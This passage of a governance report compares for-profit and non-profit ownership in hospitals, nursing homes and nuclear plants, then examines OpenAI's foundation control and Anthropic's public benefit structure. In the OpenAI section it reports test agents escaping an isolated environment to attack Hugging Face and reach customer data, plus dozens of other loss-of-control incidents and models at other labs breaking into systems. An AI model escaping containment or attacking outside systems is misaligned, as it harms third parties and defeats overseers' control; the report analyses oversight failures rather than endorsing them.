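Other reviewers doubted that any single figure could summarise the hospital research. *Hospital ownership and quality of care* (Eggleston, Shen and colleagues, 2008) reviewed 31 studies and found that the pooled result depended on which ones were included. Many of the studies also covered the same hospitals, so their results were not independent. An earlier version of the review, covering 46 studies, attributed most of the disagreement between studies to their methods of analysis. Even so, the 2008 review found systematic differences between owners in several contexts.

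Newer studies have not settled the matter. In *Patient Outcomes and Nurse Understaffing in For-Profit Hospitals*, 71% of nurses at American for-profit hospitals said staffing was unsafe, compared with 54% at non-profits. Nurses at the for-profits were also less confident that managers would resolve safety concerns. But *Hospital Financial Structure and Unplanned Rehospitalization Following Acute Myocardial Infarction* found that slightly fewer heart-attack patients died during their first stay at for-profit hospitals (6.26%, against 6.53% at non-profits), though more had to return unexpectedly within 30 days.

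### Hospitals that changed owners

A hospital that converts to for-profit status offers a better test, because researchers can compare it before and after it converts. It keeps its location and, at least at first, many of its staff. To account for trends that affect every hospital, such as new treatments, researchers subtract the change at similar hospitals that did not convert from the change at those that did, a method known as difference-in-differences.

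The Incidental Economist's *What happens when hospitals flip to for-profit status?* describes a study by Karen Joynt, John Orav and Ashish Jha of 237 American hospitals that became for-profit between 2003 and 2010. The study compared them with 631 hospitals of similar size and teaching status in the same markets. Profit margins rose by 2.2 percentage points at the converting hospitals and by 0.4 points at the others, so the estimated effect of conversion was 1.8 points. Healio's *Converted for-profit hospitals improved revenues, not outcomes* (2014) gives a confidence interval of 0.5 to 3.1 points.

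The death rate hardly changed among patients covered by Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. The estimated effect was a fall of 0.2 percentage points, with an interval from a fall of 0.5 to a rise of 0.2. Conversion also had no clear effect on whether hospitals followed recommended procedures, or on the share of poor or minority patients they treated.

This counts against the view that the profit motive reliably makes care more dangerous, and against the hospital companies' argument that the money from conversion would improve care. However, the interval includes small effects in either direction. If 10% of patients normally die, a rise of 0.2 points would be a 2% increase, the same size as the gap Devereaux and colleagues found.

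The method is valid only if both groups would have changed in the same way without the conversions. They may not have, because the converting hospitals began with lower margins, and a struggling hospital might have got worse under its old owners. A buyer may also bring experienced managers and money for equipment, so a conversion changes more than who may take the surplus. The study also lacked a reliable measure of charity care. *Corporate behavior when running the firm for stakeholders* (2025) describes a related worry, that hospitals run for shareholders may cut unprofitable services that are valuable to the community.

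Conversions in the 1990s look worse. Joynt, Orav and Jha noted that most earlier research linked them to higher margins and higher death rates. They suggested that conditions had changed because public programmes and campaign groups had since begun to monitor hospital quality. If so, conversion may have become less dangerous because poor care had become easier to see. But the older and newer studies also covered different hospitals, so monitoring is only one possible explanation.

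### Nursing homes

Poor care is easier to hide in a nursing home, for the reasons Hansmann gave. Glaeser and Shleifer cite evidence that for-profit homes used more sedatives than non-profit homes, a cheap way to keep residents quiet.

*Quality of care in for-profit and not-for-profit nursing homes* (Comondore, Devereaux and colleagues, 2009) reviewed 82 studies with data from 1965 to 2003. In 40 studies, all the statistically significant differences favoured non-profit homes, while in three they all favoured for-profit homes. The remaining studies had less consistent results. The table shows the pooled results for the four most common measures of quality.

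| Measure | Non-profit homes compared with for-profit homes | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Amount or training of staff | 11% higher | 7% to 14% higher |
| Odds of having a pressure ulcer | 9% lower | 2% to 17% lower |
| Odds of physical restraint | 7% lower | 18% lower to 5% higher |
| Faults recorded by inspectors | 10% fewer | 22% fewer to 4% more |

The staffing difference was about 25 minutes of care per resident per day. Non-profit homes also had about six fewer residents per 1,000 with pressure ulcers, which are painful and preventable. Some of the non-profit homes belonged to governments, but the pattern also held in the 34 studies that compared companies with private non-profits.

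None of the studies assigned residents to homes at random. Many adjusted for things like age, illness and dementia, but their results still varied widely, and Comondore and colleagues could not explain why.

Research outside the United States is also mixed. *Association of long-term care facility ownership and location on residents' mortality* found that residents of for-profit homes in Australian cities had a 13% higher risk of death (interval 9% to 18%) than residents of non-profits, but were not significantly more likely to need emergency care or go into hospital unexpectedly. *Do public nursing home care providers deliver higher quality than private providers?* found no significant difference between Swedish for-profit and non-profit homes. Among 10,168 German homes, *Trade-off Between Quality, Price, and Profit Orientation in Germany's Nursing Homes* found slightly lower quality in for-profit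 ones, mainly among the cheaper homes, and no significant gap in the most expensive fifth.

Even comparisons of death rates can be misleading. *Facility ownership and mortality among older adults residing in care homes* describes an Illinois study that found 3% lower mortality in for-profit homes, but counted only people who died in the home. For-profit homes were more likely to send dying residents to hospital, so the study may have missed more deaths among their residents.

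### When private equity buys a nursing home

Gupta and colleagues studied what happened when private equity firms bought nursing homes. These investment firms usually borrow heavily to buy companies and hope to make large profits within a few years. The data, from 2000 to 2017, covered about 12,400 for-profit homes and 4.2 million Medicare patients who came for short stays. Private equity firms bought 1,674 of the homes.

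All of these homes were for-profit, so the study examines the effect of replacing owners who could already take profits with owners who had stronger reasons to maximise them quickly. It does not directly test the effect of non-profit status.

Gupta and colleagues compared each nursing home before and after its sale, allowing for changes at other homes. They found that the share of patients who died during their stay or in the following 90 days rose by 0.3 percentage points, or about 2%. But the homes also began to admit healthier patients, which would hide some of the harm.

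To correct for this, Gupta and colleagues compared patients by how close they lived to a private equity home. Patients tend to choose a home nearby, but distance had no connection with their recorded health risks, so this comparison comes closer to assigning patients to homes at random. They estimated the increase in deaths at 11%.

The estimate depends heavily on the correction, as the gap between 2% and 11% shows. Nursing assistants' hours per patient fell by 3%, which supports the conclusion that care got worse, and deaths had not been rising at the homes before the sales. But the correction for distance removed an apparent 8.5% rise in pressure ulcers. Gupta and colleagues also could not fully account for how investors chose which homes to buy, so other homes might have responded differently.

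Some patients may even have benefited. The homes employed more registered nurses, who provide the most medical care, and seem to have maintained quality for high-risk patients. The average rise in deaths came from lower-risk patients, who may depend more on nursing assistants.

### Nuclear plants sold into competitive markets

In the late 1990s and early 2000s, American utilities sold about half the country's nuclear reactors to independent power producers. Regulators had set the utilities' prices to cover their costs, whereas the new owners sold electricity at market prices. Critics feared that the new owners would cut corners on safety.

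*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared changes at nuclear plants that were sold with changes at those that stayed under price regulation, allowing for differences in size and technology. It found that safety improved after the sales. In a summary for a London School of Economics blog, Hausman (2014) reported fewer fires, fewer unplanned power changes, fewer serious enforcement actions and less radiation exposure for workers. The estimates were imprecise because unsafe events are rare.

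Utilities can have shareholders too, so this is another comparison between weaker and stronger profit incentives. Hausman's explanation is that a closed plant earns nothing. Suppose a plant makes $1 million a day above its running costs, and a $2 million repair would cut the chance of a 30-day shutdown from 15% to 5%. The repair saves $3 million on average, so an owner who sells at market prices should pay for it. Under the old system the utility had less to gain, because when something went wrong its customers paid much of the cost.

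The improvement may be smaller than it first appeared. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis of emergency shutdowns after correcting what they considered problems with the data and methods. The effect became much smaller, and was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) replied in *Comment*. The evidence that market incentives made the plants safer is therefore weak, but neither analysis suggests that the incentives made them more dangerous.

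Nobody could measure the change in catastrophe risk, so Hausman assumed that plants with fewer small accidents were less likely to have a large one. She also cautioned that owners' limited liability for a catastrophe leaves them with too little reason to prevent one. The threat of lost revenue encouraged them to make repairs, but that threat depended on a strict regulator that could close an unsafe plant. An owner who expected to shut a plant soon anyway might skip the repairs.

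### When poor quality costs the owner money

These results make sense if stronger profit incentives are most dangerous where poor quality costs the owner little. A fault at a nuclear plant can stop production, which immediately loses the owner money, but a nursing home that employs fewer assistants may keep the same income. American nursing homes get about 75% of their revenue from the government, according to Gupta and colleagues, and patients hardly respond to published quality ratings. The fall in quality after private equity buyouts was concentrated in homes that relied more on Medicare.

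Competition can make owners care more about quality. Gupta and colleagues cite work by Gandhi, Song and Upadrashta, who found that private equity ownership increased nurse availability where nursing homes faced more competition and reduced it where they faced less. A home with nearby rivals may lose patients if its care becomes obviously bad. The German results may have a similar explanation, since people who can afford an expensive home usually have more choice. But expensive homes can also afford to provide better care.

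Hospitals fall in between. Doctors can notice poor care and send their patients elsewhere, but many failures are hard to distinguish from the effects of illness. That would fit the small and inconsistent differences between hospitals with different types of owner. The explanation is tentative, because these industries differ in many other ways and researchers knew most of the results before anyone could test whether it predicted them.

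### What carries over to AI labs

If an AI lab's model stops working or deletes a customer's files, the customer notices and the lab may lose sales. As with the nuclear plant, a company has almost as much reason as a charity to prevent such faults. But if a lab spends less on checking whether its model could help criminals, its sales may not suffer. This is more like cutting staff at a nursing home, and here the theory predicts that a non-profit would take more care.

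However, the model assumes that buyers will pay a non-profit more because they expect better quality. If customers won't pay extra for strangers' safety, a selfish founder will always choose a company, even though a non-profit would be safer. Donors or governments would then have to provide the incentive to found a non-profit.

The head of a non-profit AI lab may value what money can buy for the lab almost as much as a commercial lab's owners value cash. Once a nursing home's manager has a nice enough office, another dollar of surplus is worth little to her. But the head of a charity at the frontier, like the directors of the imaginary non-profit lab, may want every dollar for chips. In the model this pushes *d* towards 1, and the non-profit's advantage almost vanishes. Hospitals and nursing homes do not race to invent a technology before their rivals, so studies of them probably miss much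 of this effect.

A good record on small accidents may also be a poor guide to catastrophic risk in AI. A nuclear plant that maintains its equipment well can reduce small and large faults together, but an AI lab might fix the everyday mistakes that annoy customers and still miss a rare and much more dangerous behaviour.

There are also far too few AI labs to compare their catastrophes the way researchers compare patients' deaths. Suppose five commercial labs each had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and five charities each had a 0.5% chance. The charities would be twice as safe, but there would still be a 47% chance that none of the ten labs caused a catastrophe in ten years, which would leave both groups with identical records.

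## OpenAI and the charity that controls it

With so few AI labs to compare, some of the best evidence comes from following a single lab as its rules change. OpenAI started as a charity, then became a charity running a business whose investors could earn only limited returns. Since October 2025 it has been a public benefit corporation (PBC), and a charity appoints its directors. OpenAI is a hard test of charitable control because the business is now so valuable that blocking a decision may cost investors, employees and the charity itself billions of dollars.

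### A charity with a capped business

OpenAI's founders incorporated it in Delaware in 2015 as a non-profit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most kinds of valuable work, benefits all of humanity. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's non-profits, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are everybody, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

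In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made an unusual promise to stop competing with and start helping a careful project that shared its values if that project came close to building AGI first. In the race model described earlier, this amounts to promising an enmity of zero towards a careful rival.

The subsidiary that OpenAI set up in 2019 could pay profits to investors up to a cap. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, so someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. Anything beyond the cap would go to the charity.

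A cap that high has little effect on ordinary decisions, because until investors reach it, they gain from extra profit just as shareholders in any company do. The cap would matter only if OpenAI became one of the most profitable companies in history, in which case the public would receive much of the wealth.

The charity's legal control was a stronger safeguard. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed the later changes, says that the charity managed the business and that the mission came before profit. OpenAI also reserved AGI technology for the charity to govern, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's inventions did not cover that technology. OpenAI's *Our structure* maintains that the charity has governed and controlled the business throughout.

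### The dismissal of Sam Altman

The charity's board dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in the company, had no vote.

Microsoft soon offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and brought him back. Within five days of the dismissal, the board agreed to reinstate him, and three of the four directors who had voted him out gave up their seats.

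The evidence is mixed on whether Altman's dismissal was a fight between safety and profit, as people often describe it. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not worries about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, but even on her account the board was not trying to stop a particular model.

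The crisis did test whether the charity could choose who ran its business. The charity had every legal right it needed to do so, but it still failed. A lab's models and computers are worth much less without the people who know how to use them, and those people could all have left for Microsoft.

Many of the staff had a financial reason to want Altman back, because they were about to sell stakes in a deal that reportedly valued OpenAI at $86 billion. But many also admired him, and the board had barely explained why it fired him. Employees of a charity with no investors might have rebelled too, although they would have had more trouble finding another employer to hire them all at once.

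### How control drifts towards people who want returns

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales had described a related problem in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017). They noticed that a company can end up in the hands of someone who cares only about profit even when most of its owners care about other things. They called this "amoral drift".

Suppose a clean factory has 1,000 owners, each with one share worth $100. A buyer who plans to save money by polluting the river offers $110 a share. The pollution would do $50,000 of harm to people downstream. Most owners would give up $10 to prevent that much harm, so if they voted on the sale, they would reject it.

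But the buyer approaches them separately and needs only slightly more than half the shares. Each owner realises that her share almost certainly won't decide the outcome. If she refused, she would lose $10 and protect nobody, so she sells. Most of the others reason the same way, and the buyer gets the factory.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review chapter, applies the idea to AI labs with unusual legal structures. The comparison is loose, because nobody bought OpenAI from its charity in 2023, but the charity did depend on investors and employees who could each withdraw. Once most of her colleagues had signed the letter, even an engineer who wanted the board to win had a reason to sign, because a lab with a few dozen people left could not have done much for safety.

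If the theory is right, control should keep moving towards those who value returns, even if nobody intends to abandon the mission. OpenAI's December 2024 proposal seemed to confirm this. A PBC would run the whole business, while the charity would hire its own staff and work on health care, education and science.

### What the attorneys general changed

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review in October 2024 after hearing of OpenAI's plans, and she hired an independent financial adviser to study them. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was also investigating. Under pressure from both, OpenAI agreed in 2025 that the charity would keep control of the new company. Jennings and Bonta then negotiated conditions and announced in October 2025 that they would not object.

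The table, which draws on Not For Private Gain's comparison, shows how the result differs from the old structure and from the original proposal.

| | 2019 to 2025 | OpenAI's proposal of December 2024 | Outcome in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| What does the charity control? | Management of the business | Nothing beyond a minority shareholder's votes | It appoints the directors and approves safety decisions |
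| Does the charity govern AGI? | Yes | No | It has no special right to |
| What does the charity own? | About 2%, plus profits above the caps | Roughly 9% to 19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares if their value rises tenfold |

The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, ended up with less power than it had before but much more than OpenAI had first offered. It also became far richer, with a stake that Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) put at $130 billion.

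### The rules since October 2025

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, sets out the main conditions. Only the Foundation may appoint the company's directors, and it may also dismiss them. Shareholders may dismiss directors by a two-thirds vote, but shareholders other than the Foundation may remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Investors can therefore remove a few directors they find too cautious, but they cannot choose the replacements.

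In most decisions, OpenAI's directors must balance interests like the directors of any PBC, but on safety and security they must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. In the earlier example, where a three-month delay would cost shareholders $100 million and prevent $200 million of expected harm, the directors ought to wait because they may not weigh that loss against the harm.

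The directors might still find a reason to count the $100 million. The mission is for AGI to benefit humanity, and a director could sincerely believe that this will happen only if OpenAI stays ahead of less careful labs, and that it needs the money to do so. The rule excludes the argument that the owners are entitled to a profit, but not the argument that OpenAI needs the money to compete, which may be more dangerous.

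The Safety and Security Committee is meant to enforce the rule. It is part of the Foundation's board and oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models. Its chair may not be a director of the company, but may attend the company's board meetings and see the information its directors see. The committee can demand precautions or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

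Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI needs the committee's consent to start a risky test or only to release a model. The company and the Foundation were to define the committee's approval right in a contract, which they have not published. An earlier document that set out the committee's authority is not public either.

The Foundation's wealth gives it a reason to hesitate before using these powers. Its 26% stake was worth $130 billion, which valued the whole company at $500 billion. If a delay reduced that value by 1%, the Foundation would lose $1.3 billion, more than the minimum it promised to give away in 2026. Directors who want to fund cures for diseases may be reluctant to accept that loss.

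Not For Private Gain also fears that the Foundation's right to extra shares will make the committee favour speed, because the right depends on the shares' value rising at least tenfold within 15 years. The effect on any single release is probably small, since a delay of a few months would rarely decide whether the shares gain the required amount, about 17% a year for 15 years. The right gives the Foundation more reason to oppose a long halt in development.

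### Two formal requests to delay a model

Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified in May 2026 at the trial of *Musk v. Altman* that it had formally requested a delay "two times" and had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. According to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain (2026), he added that there had been no pushback.

The delays are evidence that the committee is not purely ceremonial. But it is hard to tell how much it achieved, because the public does not know which models it delayed, for how long, or what changed in the meantime. OpenAI's own staff might also have delayed them without the committee.

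The company may not have pushed back because it respects the committee, or because the committee has asked only for delays that did the company little harm. In 2023 the charity's power collapsed when it tried something that the staff and investors strongly opposed, and we can't tell from two uncontested delays whether it would survive a similar conflict now.

### Nine directors with two jobs

Nine of the Foundation's 11 board members also sit on the company's board, so most of the people who decide for the Foundation whether to dismiss the company's directors are themselves directors of the company.

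The agreements gave OpenAI a year to have at least one director besides Kolter who served only the Foundation. OpenAI met this condition on 9 September 2026 by appointing Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher who had once worked there. The *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy page that grades OpenAI on its promises, calls this the bare minimum. Two directors indeed can't outvote nine, but Christiano's expertise may matter more than his vote, because he can spot weaknesses in evidence of safety that a banker might miss.

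David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined in July, serve on both boards and, according to Not For Private Gain, run companies that buy from OpenAI. The *OpenAI Report Card* reports that Altman, who is also on both boards, holds more than $2 billion in stakes in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. These ties show a limit of the non-distribution constraint, which leaves directors free to profit from businesses that trade with the charity's subsidiary, though they don't prove that anyone made a bad decision. Conflict-of-interest policies have to deal with such ties, and OpenAI has not disclosed the details of its own.

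Dual membership also has an advantage, because directors who sit on the company's board know more about its plans than outsiders would. A charity that learned of a new model only when the company asked for approval would be easy to mislead. The agreements give the committee's chair the right to attend the company's meetings, which is meant to provide this benefit without the conflict. But he is one part-time director and needs people to follow up on what he hears.

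There is no public sign that he has them. The company must give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff and resources it reasonably needs for its mission. Not For Private Gain found that the Foundation had hired people to make grants and run its operations, but found nobody whose job was to help oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and called the Foundation a grantmaking organisation.

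Lack of money cannot explain this. Suppose the Foundation employed 20 specialists at $500,000 each, a hypothetical but generous salary. They would cost $10 million a year, or 1% of the $1 billion it promised in grants. Either the directors do not think the committee needs its own staff, or it has some that OpenAI has not mentioned.

### A word missing from a tax form

OpenAI's tax filing for 2024 described its mission without the word "safely", which had appeared in every earlier filing, according to Fortune (2026). Critics treated the omission as important, and the *OpenAI Report Card* states that OpenAI removed safety from its mission.

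The new wording may reflect OpenAI's priorities, but it did not release the directors from any duty. A charity's legal purpose is set out in its certificate of incorporation, and the California agreement requires OpenAI's purpose there to stay the same. The Delaware Department of Justice still describes the mission as including the safe development of AGI.

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, is a better guide to how well the charity supervises the company. It sets out how dangerous a model may be before OpenAI must add safeguards or stop. OpenAI was supposed to add rules for models at the highest level of danger before it built one. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI placed its model Astra at that level for hacking ability without having added those rules. OpenAI had announced in August that it would update the framework, but the committee, whose job includes reviewing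 such processes, could have insisted on an update a year earlier.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models in an environment it had tried to isolate from the internet. AI agents running on the models got out and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved about 700 agents, according to a court filing described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the agents had reached five customer datasets.

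According to Not For Private Gain, which draws on OpenAI's own reports, there had been warnings. Staff connected suspicious activity to the tests in late June but advised that stopping them "was not required". In early July agents crashed an internal server, and OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing three days later. OpenAI's system for monitoring the models' reasoning was not running on these tests. The non-profit METR investigated how the agents had behaved, but the role of the charity's committee remains unknown.

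The committee's best-known power, to halt a release, was of little use here because these agents did their damage during a test, before there was a release to approve. A rule that focuses on release is based on the assumption that a model is harmless while it stays inside the lab, which was wrong in this case.

The committee's wider duty to oversee model development did cover the tests. If nobody told the committee about the warnings, it needed better information, which its own staff might have supplied. If it knew and let the tests continue, the directors' judgement was at fault, and more information would not have helped. OpenAI has not said which happened, but it did say the committee would oversee the company's investigation of the incident.

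OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments, more monitoring and more money for stopping misbehaving models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). It later paused some of its training, and The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* quotes it as saying it did so "at a real competitive cost".

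The incidents of 2026 are weak evidence that charitable control made no difference. Models from Anthropic and Meta, which no charity controls, also broke into other organisations' systems that year, although Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's case arguably the most serious. However, a single incident is little guide to how often incidents happen under different rules, and companies that monitor their models more closely may discover more of them. The stronger criticism is that the Foundation had a specific duty to oversee work of this kind and has given the public no evidence that it was doing so.

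### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI and the Foundation. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and accuses OpenAI of ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. Bonta blamed a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 occasions when it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that the company reported these incidents itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. No court has ruled on any of the claims. An OpenAI spokesman told CBS News that the suit singles out the company for a problem every major lab has identified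 (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

Bonta named the Foundation as a defendant, but he could have brought both of his claims, unfair competition and public nuisance, against an ordinary company. The case may therefore be better evidence of the legal pressure on AI companies in general than of whether the charity kept its promises.

The fines could be small. California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both defendants, they would owe $400,000, which would not deter a company of this size. Courts can count violations in other ways, though. The state is also asking for profits from the alleged misconduct and for orders to change how OpenAI works, and those orders could cost far more than the fines.

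### Who can hold the charity to its promises

Elon Musk, who had helped to fund the charity, tried to enforce its original mission himself. In *Musk v. Altman*, he accused OpenAI and its leaders of betraying that mission for profit. The court dismissed the case in 2026 because he had filed it too late, and did not decide whether he was right. The trial is relevant to this question mainly for the testimony of people such as Kolter and Taylor.

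That leaves the attorneys general as the main enforcers. They usually lack the resources to watch charities closely, as Hwang and Lund observed, but the 2025 agreements help by giving California regular meetings with OpenAI's leaders and advance notice of major changes. In May 2026 EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations, asked Bonta to reopen the deal because of evidence from the trial, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026).

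The agreement requires the company to report publicly at least once a year on its progress towards the mission. Not For Private Gain found no such report in September 2026, when the first year had several weeks left, and none appears to have come out by early December. The agreement gives no date for the first report, so OpenAI may not consider it late. Until one appears, the public depends mostly on court testimony and on what OpenAI chooses to announce.

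### Did charitable control fail, or did it lack the means?

Many critics think charitable control of a commercial lab was bound to fail. In their view, the charity lost its authority when it accepted investors, and the events of 2023 only made this obvious. The *OpenAI Report Card* argues that it was "never realistic" to expect OpenAI to put its mission ahead of profit under the present arrangement.

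A more hopeful view is that oversight by a charity has not been properly tried. The Foundation has no known oversight staff, most of its directors also serve the company, and its committee may not have heard about the warnings before July. A hospital regulator with no inspectors would also miss a lot, but that would not show that regulation is useless.

The second view fits the Hugging Face incident better. Specialists who worked for the Foundation and could read the test reports might have asked why OpenAI was continuing after agents had crashed a server. Employing them would cost little, and the Foundation already has a contractual right to support from the company. The attorneys general could press the Foundation to use that right.

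The first view is more convincing about 2023. The board then had full legal control and no large fortune at stake, and several of its members were independent of the business. But it lacked staff who would stay and a way to pay for computers if Microsoft turned against it, and an attorney general cannot supply either. A charity could perhaps win staff loyalty and keep a cash reserve, but most of the Foundation's wealth is in OpenAI shares, which would lose value in such a crisis.

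OpenAI rejects the choice between a non-profit and a commercial firm, describing its structure as "ensuring the company's mission and commercial success advance together". But it also agreed to a rule that forbids its directors to consider shareholders' interests in safety decisions, which would be unnecessary unless the mission and commercial success could conflict. If they do, the charity may need to overrule the company, so it matters that the same people run both.

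If OpenAI sells shares to the public, the new shareholders could press to change the charity's control of the company, even though they would know when they bought that the charity appoints the board. OpenAI confidentially filed for such a sale in June 2026 (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). The Foundation's power to appoint directors comes from a special class of share, and the California Attorney General agreed that the Foundation's board may give up those shares. OpenAI would have to notify him at least 21 days before a change of control, but the agreement does not give him a veto, so he might have to go to court to stop it.

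On both views, the Foundation can delay a model when the company is willing to wait. They differ over what would happen if the committee blocked a model that OpenAI badly wanted to release, and there is no public record of it doing so. The directors would be in a better legal position than in 2023, because the company's charter now requires them to ignore the shareholders' losses. Some employees might support them, judging by the number who signed the July letter about the pace of AI. But staff could still leave for a rival, and the nine directors who serve on both boards would have to choose between one board's safety decision and the other's business plans.

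## Anthropic, its trust and the public benefit corporation

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC) with no parent charity. It takes investors' money but tries to keep them from controlling the company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects some of the company's directors, and a special share gives Anthropic's founders a majority in most shareholder votes. If this design works, a lab can raise as much money as any other company without having to put profit first, which weakens the case for a non-profit lab.

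### What the law requires of directors

A PBC's directors must balance shareholders' interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its public purpose, but the law does not rank the three. In the earlier example of a three-month delay, Anthropic's directors could lawfully wait to prevent harm, or launch to spare shareholders the cost of waiting. OpenAI's directors could not cite the shareholders' loss, since they may consider only the mission in safety decisions.

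CNA reports that Anthropic told investors the law protects directors from liability if they make informed, disinterested decisions that consider all three interests. A director who studied the test results and thought about possible victims would probably not be liable, whichever way she voted.

A PBC must also develop standards for meeting its purpose and report on its progress at least once every two years. No law requires an independent audit. Some PBCs seek certification from B Lab, a non-profit, but B Lab assesses general social and environmental practices, which have little to do with whether a model is dangerous. A company could truthfully report that its models had sped up medical research, and readers would have no agreed way to weigh that benefit against a higher risk of cyberattacks.

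### Who can enforce the purpose

Shareholders may sue the directors for failing to pursue the public benefit if they own 2% of the stock or shares worth $2 million. At the end of Anthropic's first day of trading, 2% of the company was worth about $26 billion, so the $2 million threshold is much easier to meet. About 21,000 shares would have met it. Investors may combine their holdings, so 200 people with $10,000 of stock each could bring a case.

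Winning in court would be harder, because the directors would only have to show that they had considered the public benefit. There are very few court decisions to guide either side. Etsy, the online marketplace, gave this uncertainty as one of its reasons for not becoming a PBC in 2017.

Another problem is that many of the people AI could harm cannot sue to enforce a PBC's purpose. If criminals used a model to attack a hospital, the patients might sue over their injuries, but they could not ask a court to enforce Anthropic's purpose. An attorney general can enforce a charity's purpose, but only investors can enforce a PBC's, and they may lose money if the company becomes more careful.

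### Refusing a high offer

Earlier in 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that a PBC's directors, unlike those of an ordinary company, do not have to get the highest reasonable price when they sell the company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, used Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to explain to Boston 25 News why this matters. Musk offered so much more than the directors' advisers thought Twitter was worth that, Gadinis said, the directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. A PBC's directors could have considered factors other than price.

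The ruling allows directors to turn down a rich buyer but does not require them to. It also does not stop a buyer who approaches the shareholders one by one, as in the example of the polluting factory. Anthropic's share structure guards against this, because someone who bought every voting share on the stock market would still have less than half of the votes.

### Five classes of share

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October to sell shares to the public, describes five classes of stock.

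| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes certain directors | No |
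| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on limited matters | No |

Classes F and T have one share each. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that issuing new stock cannot dilute the Class F share. The filing warns holders of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

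Each founder has one vote in the founders' company, and the majority decides how to use the Class F share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The founders together own about 10% of Anthropic's stock, but a majority of four, with about 6%, can outvote every other shareholder on general matters. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F votes follow the split among Class A shareholders.

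Founders lose their place if they quit, die or sell too many shares, or if the others remove them for cause, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. They can give shares away much more freely than they can sell them, and Lichtenberg calculates that a founder could give away 98% of their shares and still have a say. The Class F share disappears if the number of remaining founders stays below three for 90 days.

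### What investors bought in November 2026

In its share offering, Anthropic offered 980 million Class A shares at $83 each, all but about 24 million of them new (Anthropic, 2026). Trading began on 19 November and the sale closed the next day. The banks running the sale also used their option to buy extra shares. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the offering and the $26 billion private sale raised nearly $120 billion in total, of which Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion after costs and payments to existing shareholders who sold.

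All seven private buyers received Class N shares. Amazon and Google together own about 28% of Anthropic, but that stock gives them no general voting rights. Their leverage comes mainly from the contracts described earlier.

Anthropic put another 847 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, into its Public Benefit Fund. They were worth about $70 billion at the offer price. The fund has a large stake in a lab but, unlike the OpenAI Foundation, no say in how the lab operates.

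Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted that some investors might value the stock less because Anthropic is a PBC, and called that status more important than OpenAI's foundation. The comparison seems wrong because OpenAI's commercial company is also a PBC and has a stricter rule for safety decisions. Nobody knows what Anthropic's shares would have sold for without its unusual structure, but the structure did not prevent a record sale.

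### How Anthropic chooses its seven directors

Press accounts differ on whether the trust elects three or four of the seven directors. The filing gives the trust "generally" the authority to elect and remove a majority of the board, and an exception to that authority explains the difference.

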